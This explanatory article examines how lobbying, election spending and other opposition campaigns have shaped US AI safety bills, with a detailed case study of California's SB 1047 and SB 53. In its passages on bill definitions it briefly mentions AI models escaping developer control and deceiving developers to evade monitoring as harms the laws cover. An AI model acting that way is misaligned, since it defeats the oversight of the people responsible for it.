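# How organized opposition campaigns have shaped AI safety legislation

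## What do AI safety bills require, and at what stages can opponents act?

An AI safety bill is a proposed law that makes companies assess, disclose or reduce the risk of serious harm from the AI models they develop. Since 2024, legislators in several US states have introduced such bills, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted them. The European Union has a broader law, the AI Act, which puts similar duties on developers of the largest models. Congress has debated a national law but has not passed one. An opposition campaign is coordinated lobbying, election spending or messaging intended to defeat, weaken or delay a bill, or to unseat its sponsors. AI developers, investors, trade associations and the White House have all taken part in campaigns against AI safety bills, and rival groups campaign for the bills. It is fairly easy to document how much campaigning there has been,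 but harder to determine whether it changed the law.

### Which models and which harms

The bills target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters use a stand-in, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to build the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California and New York ended up with the same two thresholds. The EU's strictest tier starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth as many.

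An amendment that raises a law's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations can exempt most developers without changing the law's safety requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine bills, codes and company commitments, cites May 2026 estimates that put three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers rarely publish the real figures, and newer models have probably joined the upper group since then.

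The range of harms covered is narrow too. Under the Illinois text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or grave crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A biased hiring tool falls outside this definition however much damage it does, though other AI laws deal with such tools.

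### The recurring duties

CSIS found four duties in all nine of the documents it compared: write a safety plan, publish it, assess each model's risks, and take steps to reduce them. Under the Illinois text, a large developer must explain in its plan how it decides that a model has become dangerous and what it will do then. It must also describe how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and how it manages models that it uses only in-house. The state leaves the danger threshold to the developer, but penalizes a developer that breaks its own plan. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of California's version writes into law what major companies already claim to do. But these laws also require a company to publish and justify any material change to its plan within 30 days, so it can't quietly drop a commitment as it could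 a voluntary promise.

By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its plan, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. No official has to approve the release, so the company decides what to do about a bad result. Some drafts went further. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases posing certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

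Incident reporting covers what happens after testing. The engrossed Illinois bill, the version the state senate sent to the house, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives them 15 days. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Reportable events include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. Outsiders would seldom learn of such an event on their own, which is one reason for the whistleblower clauses. These forbid developers to retaliate against employees who work on such risks and report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or a responsible manager.

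Outside audits have been harder to keep in a bill. CSIS found that drafts in California and New York required third-party evaluation, but the final texts did not. Illinois kept its audit requirement. From January 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to their unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the report. The developer and auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the requirement a first. In September 2026, California enacted two laws about auditors. One sets criteria for independent verification organizations. The other, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), creates a state registry and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits from 2029.

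Penalties are small relative to the size of the companies. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general may sue. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. These penalties are separate from liability, which means paying damages to people harmed by a model. The Illinois text gives those people no new right to sue, though some bills elsewhere have tried to go further.

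A company or legislator can object to all this in good faith. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's audit laws because national and international standards were still developing and separate Californian rules might add to a patchwork. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from another trade association, attributes the governor's 2024 veto of California's SB 1047 to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Similar doubts exist outside the industry. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors starting with mandated transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A company's position can also differ from one bill to the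 next, as when OpenAI raised concerns about SB 1047 but supported the 2026 audit laws.

### The path of a bill

Suppose a state senator introduces a bill in January with every duty described above, including yearly audits, and a maximum fine of $10 million. Opponents can win by defeating the bill, diluting it so that a weaker law passes, delaying it, or having a higher authority override it. They also have plenty of time. California's SB 53 moved fairly smoothly but still took almost nine months from its introduction on January 7, 2025 to its signature on September 29, according to Plural Policy's legislative tracker, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

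The bill goes first to a committee, a small group of legislators who hold hearings, rewrite the text and decide whether it reaches the full chamber. An opponent therefore has only a few people to persuade. Its lobbyists testify, give members replacement wording, or privately ask the chair to leave the bill off the agenda. In many legislatures, a bill can die this way without anyone voting against it, leaving little record of why. Changing a single sentence can also weaken a bill. California's SB 53 ended up requiring developers to disclose whether they had used outside evaluators, instead of requiring them to use outside evaluators.

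Suppose the committee keeps the audits and cuts the fine to $5 million. The full chamber then votes, the second chamber holds its own committee reviews and vote, and the two must agree on one text. Campaigning tends to become more public at this point, with advertisements, calls from constituents, letters from local businesses and hints about money in the next election. Opponents can defeat the bill by winning a majority against it in either chamber. If they cannot, they can try to delay it until the session ends, when it may have to start again.

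The bill then goes to the governor, who can veto it. Most legislatures can override a veto only with a supermajority. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, citing policy reasons. Friedland (2024), in a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported those reasons and added that observers also credited robust lobbying by technology and venture capital firms and opposition from members of Congress. These explanations can both be true, which makes it hard to tell what motivated the veto.

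A governor can also bargain over a bill, and in some states the text can change after signing. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the amendment became law on March 27, 2026, nine months after the original vote. As passed, the act allowed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. JD Supra reported that the governor's office planned to lower these to $1 million and $3 million. If the imaginary bill takes the same route, its opponents will have secured a much lower fine despite losing every vote.

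Opponents can also seek a postponement, a repeal or a court order after a bill is signed but before it takes effect. Illinois's governor signed that state's act in July 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, with audits beginning a year later. Companies need time to comply, but developers have no duty to follow a provision until it takes effect.

Companies can delay a law further by asking a judge to block it, often before it takes effect, on the ground that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9, 2026 to stop a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that was due to take effect on June 30, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated equal protection.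 A federal court paused enforcement, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Such a pause gives opponents a delay without a finding that the law is invalid.

Another argument would apply more directly to frontier AI laws. Under a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause, courts read the Constitution's commerce clause as forbidding states to discriminate against interstate trade or unduly burden it, even where Congress has passed no law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration's approach, traces the federal government's use of this argument against state AI laws to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, advised Vermont legislators that the argument would probably fail because the state laws do not seem to discriminate against outsiders on purpose. That seems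 right about discrimination, since these laws treat developers in Chicago and San Francisco alike. A court would have to weigh the claim of undue burden separately.

### Pre-emption

The last stage, pre-emption, lies outside the state. Pre-emption means that a higher level of government overrides or forbids the laws of a lower one. In the United States it rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can pre-empt expressly, by stating in a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts can also infer pre-emption, and *Federal Preemption* (2019), a Congressional Research Service primer for legislators, distinguishes two main kinds of implied pre-emption. Field pre-emption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves states no room to add to it. Conflict pre-emption applies where nobody could obey both laws, or where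 the state law obstructs Congress's aims. For example, if a federal statute forbade developers to disclose certain security incidents, the imaginary state's duty to disclose them would be pre-empted even if Congress had never mentioned state law.

Federal legislation attracts opponents because one statute can undo the AI laws of every state. In July 2025, Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing AI laws. More proposals have followed, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one from June 2026.

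A president has much less power here. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to attach conditions to funding, but the order did not itself invalidate any of those laws, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That is too broad as a general rule about agencies, because a federal regulation can pre-empt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. The dispute is therefore over whether Congress has given an agency that power over AI.

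States also preempt regulation by their own cities. The Illinois text reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. It also lets developers comply by meeting federal standards, if those standards are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits.

### Who campaigns, and what they must disclose

The organizations behind a campaign differ in what they can legally do and in how much outsiders can find out about them. The election rules below are federal. Races for state office follow state rules, which vary.

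| Organization | What it does | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Company with its own or hired lobbyists | Argues its case directly to legislators and officials | Regular reports of lobbying spending and of the bills or subjects involved |
| Trade association | Lobbies on behalf of member companies | The same reports, in the association's name |
| Super PAC | Raises and spends unlimited sums on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them | Its spending, and the names of donors who give more than $200 in a year |
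| 501(c)(4) group | Lobbies, and may campaign in elections if that is not its main activity | A yearly tax return with its finances, but generally not its donors' names |
| Front group | Presents itself as independent while a company or industry funds or directs it | Whatever its legal form requires, since "front group" is not a legal category |

Gaps in federal lobbying reports make influence hard to trace. Each report gives one total for the quarter, so a company that lists an AI bill and a tax bill does not reveal how much it spent on either. The company also does not have to state which side it took. A trade association's report usually does not show which member wanted the lobbying, and members may disagree.

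Super PACs are often more transparent than 501(c)(4) groups. But a 501(c)(4) group can give money to a super PAC, and the super PAC's report then lists the nonprofit, not the people who funded it. Donations that arrive in the last weeks before a general election also generally appear in reports only after the vote.

Front groups are the hardest to identify because they conceal who funds them. An alliance of small businesses would be a front group if a large developer secretly paid for it, and it could file every form the law requires without naming the developer. A trade association that argues openly for its members is not a front group, even though they fund it.

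## How can one tell whether a campaign changed the fate of a bill?

Even complete lobbying and election reports show only that a campaign took place. Deciding whether it changed the law means estimating what would have happened without it, which no one can observe. A bill's failure is weak evidence that a campaign mattered, because most bills fail with or without one. Opponents also choose which bills to fight, so those bills differ from the rest. And a legislator who expects a hard fight may never introduce a bill, an effect that a count of failed bills would miss.

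### How often AI bills become law

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 144 of them, about 12%, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. In 2024 the share was about 16%. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) gives an average of less than 15% for state bills on all subjects. AI bills as a group therefore fail about as often as other bills.

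Most of the enacted laws have little to do with AI safety. Sixty-seven concern deepfakes, and only 28 place specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. MultiState does not report how many bills of that kind failed, so their pass rate cannot be calculated. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, allows a rough estimate. It counted 210 bills that could affect companies building or using AI, of which 20, a little under 10%, had passed their legislatures by the autumn. A few of those were still waiting for a governor's decision. The count depends heavily on the definition used. The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 1,033 AI bills in the same year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025).

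Pass rates also vary with the kind of bill and the state. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) followed 386 bills to October 2025. It found that 38.6% of bills on "responsible governance", which it treats as fairly routine institution-building, had passed, compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and trust. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) found that, across the five most common topics, Texas enacted more than a quarter of its 41 bills, while New York enacted few of its 76. The way bills are counted can exaggerate such gaps, because New York legislators often introduce one proposal as two matching bills, and MultiState counts both as introduced but only one as enacted.

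The figures for 2026 are incomplete. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new state AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, puts the number of bills at more than 1,500 in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). If the second half of 2026 adds 38 laws, as the second half of 2025 did, the year will end with 147, or a little under 10% of 1,500 bills. This percentage is rough because the two organizations may define an AI bill differently.

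There are too few bills on frontier AI to calculate a meaningful pass rate for them. In 2025 legislators in California, New York, Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois introduced bills about catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. Two of the five states enacted one that year, and Illinois did so in 2026. That is a much higher share than the general pass rate of 12%, which is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened to any particular frontier bill. Pass rates also don't show whether legislators weakened a bill before passing it. Texas's 2025 AI act counts as enacted, although legislators had removed many of its duties on private companies.

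### A constructed example

In a hypothetical set of 100 AI bills, 10 would pass if nobody opposed them. The industry campaigns against all 100, and 5 pass. The campaign defeated 5 bills, since 90 of the 95 that failed would have failed anyway, though an observer might credit it with all 95. Those 5 defeats halved the number of bills that became law, so the campaign had a large effect even though it didn't cause most of the failures.

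Opponents rarely have the money or the motive to fight every bill. Suppose they fight the 20 strongest of 100 bills. Without a campaign, 8 of those 20 would pass, as would 2 of the other 80. The campaign halves its targets' chances, so only 4 of them pass and it has stopped 4 that would have become law. But 20% of the opposed bills become law, compared with 2.5% of the unopposed ones, so an analyst comparing the two groups might conclude that opposition helps a bill. Choosing easy targets produces the opposite error, because a group that opposes only hopeless bills, or a super PAC that backs only safe candidates, will have an excellent record without having changed anything.

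Now suppose the sponsor of one strong bill hears about the campaign and decides not to introduce it. The legislature's records show 99 bills instead of 100, and no lobbying report mentions the missing one. Another sponsor might introduce a weaker bill to avoid the fight, and opponents would then appear to have won few changes. Conversely, a sponsor who expects to bargain may propose a $10 million fine while hoping for $1 million, and the cut will look like a concession to lobbyists.

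### The three tests

Three tests, of timing, attribution and comparison, help to separate a campaign's effect from what would have happened anyway.

The timing test is whether the bill changed after the campaign acted. If a committee drops a bill's audit requirement on Monday and an industry letter arrives on Thursday, the letter did not cause the change, though an earlier phone call or the expectation of a letter might have. Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because lobbyists work hardest in the weeks before a vote and almost anything a legislature does to a contested bill will follow some lobbying. Passing the test is stronger evidence when the text had been stable for months, lobbyists asked for one unusual change in a letter, and the next draft contained it.

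The attribution test is whether decision makers credit the campaign or documents show its influence. Participants have reasons to distort their accounts. Governors tend to cite policy rather than pressure, lobbyists want clients to think their money was well spent, and a defeated sponsor may prefer to blame the opposition's money rather than the bill. Emails and drafts from before the outcome are better evidence than later recollections, and an amendment that reproduces a lobbyist's wording is better still. Even a written acknowledgement can mislead. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it had made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love attributes this to agencies acknowledging comments, including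 ones they reject, to make their rules easier to defend in court.

The comparison test compares the bill's fate with that of a similar bill that faced a much weaker campaign or none. The similar bill might come from another state or an earlier year. One can also compare the clauses of a single bill that lobbyists attacked with those they ignored. No match is perfect, because states have different governors, public opinion changes between years, and lobbyists ignore clauses they consider harmless. But only this test provides an estimate of what would have happened without the campaign, so it should usually count for most. Unfortunately, it is also the test with the least evidence on AI bills.

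President Trump's executive order of December 2025 is a useful test case. Among other things, it directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband grants from states with "onerous" AI laws. Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws in 2026 by July 1, down from 39 at the same point in 2025. The timing is consistent with the order having deterred states. However, Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, which could explain up to four of the ten-state drop.

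One test is whether states with more grant money at stake held back more, and the averages don't reliably show that they did. States without a new AI law had an average of $921 million in grants, compared with $742 million for states with one. But Brennen calculated that if California enacted an AI law, that alone would reverse the gap, to $780 million for states without a law and $874 million for states with one. California has since enacted several. Brennen also cites no governor or legislator who credited the order. The order may still have discouraged particular legislatures, but the national totals are not good evidence that it did.

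### What political scientists have measured

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the broadest study of lobbying in Washington, followed a random sample of 98 lobbying issues for four years and drew on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials. Policy had not changed at all on about seven in ten of the issues after two years, and on about six in ten after four. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage because they needed to block a change at only one stage, while their opponents had to get it past every committee, chamber and official.

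The side that spent more on lobbying, or gave more to candidates, won only about half the time. This does not show that lobbying is useless, because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, which evened out the totals, and existing policy already reflected earlier victories by powerful interests. When two well-funded sides cancel each other out, either one might still lose badly if it stopped lobbying. For AI bills, the finding suggests that knowing which side spent more does little to predict the result, and that a campaign to block a bill has an advantage before it spends anything.

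McKay (2012), in *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes*, used interviews with Washington lobbyists from the 1980s to estimate the size of that advantage. By this estimate, it took about three and a half lobbyists in favor of a proposal to offset one against it. The data are old, and because lobbyists choose which proposals to work on, the ratio describes an association and may not reflect the effect of adding a lobbyist to a given bill.

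Random assignment removes the problem of selection, and a few researchers have used it. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with a political group that was seeking meetings with 191 congressional offices. Everyone due to attend was a campaign donor, but the group revealed this to only a randomly chosen set of offices. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the attendees were donors. Because the offices were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that being known as a donor improves access to senior officials. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any votes.

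Experiments on legislators' votes have produced mixed results. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) found that phone calls from constituents made Michigan legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reported four experiments with interest groups in two state legislatures and found no detectable effect of lobbying on legislators' support. The groups in such experiments are usually small and their bills fairly obscure, and no large AI developer has let researchers randomly choose which legislators it lobbies.

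*Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) used share prices to test whether companies' political contributions buy valuable favors. Very close elections are decided almost by chance, so companies whose candidate barely won should otherwise resemble companies whose candidate barely lost. If contributions bought valuable favors, shares in the first group should have done better. On average they did not, in congressional, governors' or state legislative races. Share prices also showed no meaningful gain when a donor's preferred Senate candidate became more likely to win during the campaign. These results count against the idea that ordinary corporate donations routinely buy large favors. They are less informative about AI super PACs, because a company that frightens both candidates gains the same whoever wins, and this method would miss that gain.

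Heavy spending against a bill is poor evidence that the spender expected to decide the outcome, because even a small effect can be worth the money. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated that lobbying spending barely changed the chance that a federal energy policy would pass, but that the policies were worth so much to the companies that the average return still exceeded 130%. Some estimates for single bills are larger, including Meng and Rode's for the 2009 US climate bill. A developer facing years of compliance costs could reasonably pay for a one-percentage-point reduction in a bill's chances.

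To change a bill through an election campaign, a group must also influence voters, or at least make politicians think it can. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate of the persuasive effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero, though they did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party. However, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied elections from 2000 to 2018 and found that television advertising does shift votes, and shifts more of them in lower-profile races than in presidential ones. State legislators who sponsor AI bills run in lower-profile races. They may also overestimate how much an advertising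 campaign could hurt them, and that fear could change a bill even if it is mistaken.

### Studies of the AI industry's influence

Research on AI in particular has mostly described what companies do. Denford and colleagues came closer to studying outcomes by looking for combinations of state characteristics that went with bills failing to pass. One combination was high income and a Democratic-leaning electorate. The researchers speculate that technology companies in these states persuade legislators to stall, but they did not measure lobbying. They also found fewer outright failures in states with stronger business environments, which they attribute to companies helping to improve bills. Both explanations are plausible, and the data are not enough to determine which is right.

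*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed catalogue of tactics. It lists 27 mechanisms that can enable regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation toward its own interests at the public's expense. The mechanisms include lobbying, political contributions, hiring former officials and playing down the risks of a technology. The paper identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles among themselves because they dealt with capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025.

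The total of 249 depends heavily on which articles Birhane and colleagues read. They found lobbying in 40% of the articles that researchers had shared but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. The coding also required much judgment. Two people read each of the 100 articles independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which is reasonable but leaves some doubt about whether another team would reach a similar list. Many instances have no direct link to a bill, since ignoring an existing copyright or privacy law also counts as a mechanism. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not address causal effects on regulation, so their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency rests on more than the count.

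*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence AI policy in the United States. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. These figures count how many experts mentioned each channel, and a channel that everyone mentions could still have little effect. The interviews are most useful for finding influence that can't be seen by counting bills. Successful agenda-setting may mean that no legislator ever drafts a bill, and people who work in policy are among the few who might know that this happened.

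## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed and SB 53 signed a year later?

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed the first on September 29, 2024 and signed the second exactly a year later. Having the same author and the same governor makes these bills a better comparison than most, but it is still imperfect because SB 53 demanded much less of the industry and also met much less industry opposition.

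### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training a model, a developer covered by SB 1047 would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight.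 Other harms of similar gravity also counted. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model.

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that used $100 million of compute, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers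 and startups.

### How the campaign grew

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and the state senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, according to a legal note by Bustamante. Most of the public opposition came after that vote. The Politico article *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) describes the first weeks of that opposition. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, launched a petition. Y Combinator, which invests in very young startups, sent a letter of objection to the chairs of two assembly committees. Meta then told the governor's staff and key lawmakers that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). It was the first time the company had spoken out on state AI regulation.

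The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the most public part of the campaign. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the firm set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. In July, founders questioned Wiener at a Y Combinator event, where Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a surprise appearance to attack the bill. Meta also held events to rally San Francisco startups, according to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024).

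In August the campaign gained allies in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener early in the month, and Wiener (2024) answered that he had not heard her concerns before. On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats wrote to Newsom. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House and a Newsom ally, publicly opposed the bill the next day. Some observers suspected a personal motive, because Wiener and Pelosi's daughter were possible rivals for Pelosi's seat. On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) urged the speaker of the state assembly not to pass the bill.

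These critics were less independent than they looked, because their objections relied partly on one another. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford AI researcher, wrote an article against the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that published the supporters' inside account, notes that both the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement cited her. OpenAI's letter of opposition then cited Pelosi and the other members of Congress, according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*.

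The private lobbying is less well documented. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) says opponents hired leading lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, says Andreessen Horowitz hired one of them, Newsom confidant Jason Kinney. It also says Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That sum covers SB 1047 and dozens of other subjects.

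The bill's supporters also had a coalition, led by three nonprofit sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, endorsed the bill, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Astral Codex Ten reports that after opponents published a poll with loaded wording, people from both sides agreed on a neutral question, and Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25%.

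The legislature passed the bill despite the campaign. The assembly approved it on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, according to Bustamante, or 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The senate then approved the amended text by 30 to 9. Between May and August, no votes in the senate rose from one to nine, but yes votes fell by only two.

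### Who got which amendments

The bill's text changed during the campaign. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) sent the assembly's appropriations committee a letter headed "support if amended", with a detailed list of requested changes. On August 15, Wiener announced his main amendments, which Calvin described for one of the sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the final bill.

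| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to an existing agency and kept a supervisory board |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed them |
| Before any harm occurs, punish only dishonesty, failure to have a safety plan, or imminent danger | Limited the main penalties to harm or imminent danger, but kept audits |
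| Let courts consider the quality of a developer's safety plan after a catastrophe | Made it a relevant factor |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Dropped them |
| Exempt fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million, or 10% of the original model's cost if higher | Exempted fine-tuning below $10 million |
| Drop customer checks by computing clusters | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | Kept the 72-hour deadline |

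This is much better evidence of influence than most lobbying leaves, because matching changes followed specific written requests within about three weeks, and a sponsor credited talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had also attacked the perjury clause, but Anthropic offered possible support in return for changes. After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote in a second letter that the bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, though it still had concerns about auditing and the agency's powers. Andreessen Horowitz and Meta remained opposed, even though they got some of the same concessions.

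Anthropic was not solely responsible for the amendments. Its letter cited the broad opposition to the bill as a reason to cut it back, so the louder campaign may have strengthened Anthropic's bargaining position. Some amendments also made the bill stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed adding outside audits from 2028 and removing an exemption for some developers, and the final bill brought the audits forward to 2026.

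### Were the claims about the bill true?

Y Combinator's most alarming claim, that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software, was false. The draft at that time required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But as Wiener (2024) replied on July 1, perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model's dangers would not count. Andreessen Horowitz was closer to the text when it warned on its website that misrepresenting a model's capabilities could lead to jail. Its lawyers also reasonably objected, in an August 2 letter (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024), that executives would be swearing to estimates of how much harm a model might do, and could face prosecution for leaving out some remote danger. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, so neither claim about jail was true of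 the bill that Newsom vetoed.

The claim that the bill would burden startups was also mostly wrong. The bill covered only models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 operations to train, and few startups could spend that much on a single model. Andreessen Horowitz answered that several of its companies had raised more than $100 million, but that was their total funding, not the cost of training one model. The firm also counted at least three existing models above the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Those models had used that much compute in their original training, but the threshold applied to compute used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. The firm was right that the draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning and let a state agency change the thresholds. The amendments then set the minimum at $10 million and did not let the agency change it.

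The effect on open models, whose weights anyone can download, is less clear. Critics said the shutdown duty would amount to a ban, because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The final text applied the duty only to models "controlled by" the developer, so it did not ban open models. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that the July wording attached this limit to modified copies but not to original models. If that reading was right, the legislature later fixed a mistake in the bill.

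Even so, the bill would have made it riskier to release the most powerful models openly. Before release, a developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor modified copies would enable a critical harm, and it had to account in its tests for people removing the safeguards. A company can correct a mistake after release only if it has kept the weights private. The sponsors replied that the developer would be responsible only if its model had materially contributed to the harm, and that ordinary negligence law already created similar risks. This is a fair answer to the claim that the bill would end open models, but a company like Meta, which was publishing the weights of very large models, would still have faced extra risk.

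The opponents' best arguments were about timing. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that the tests and standards the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped. Anthropic had a similar worry because it had spent months writing its own safety policy, then found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product. A state regulator with no experience of building models could easily have required the wrong precautions. Lofgren and Eshoo also thought that the few regulated companies might influence the regulator and use it against smaller rivals.

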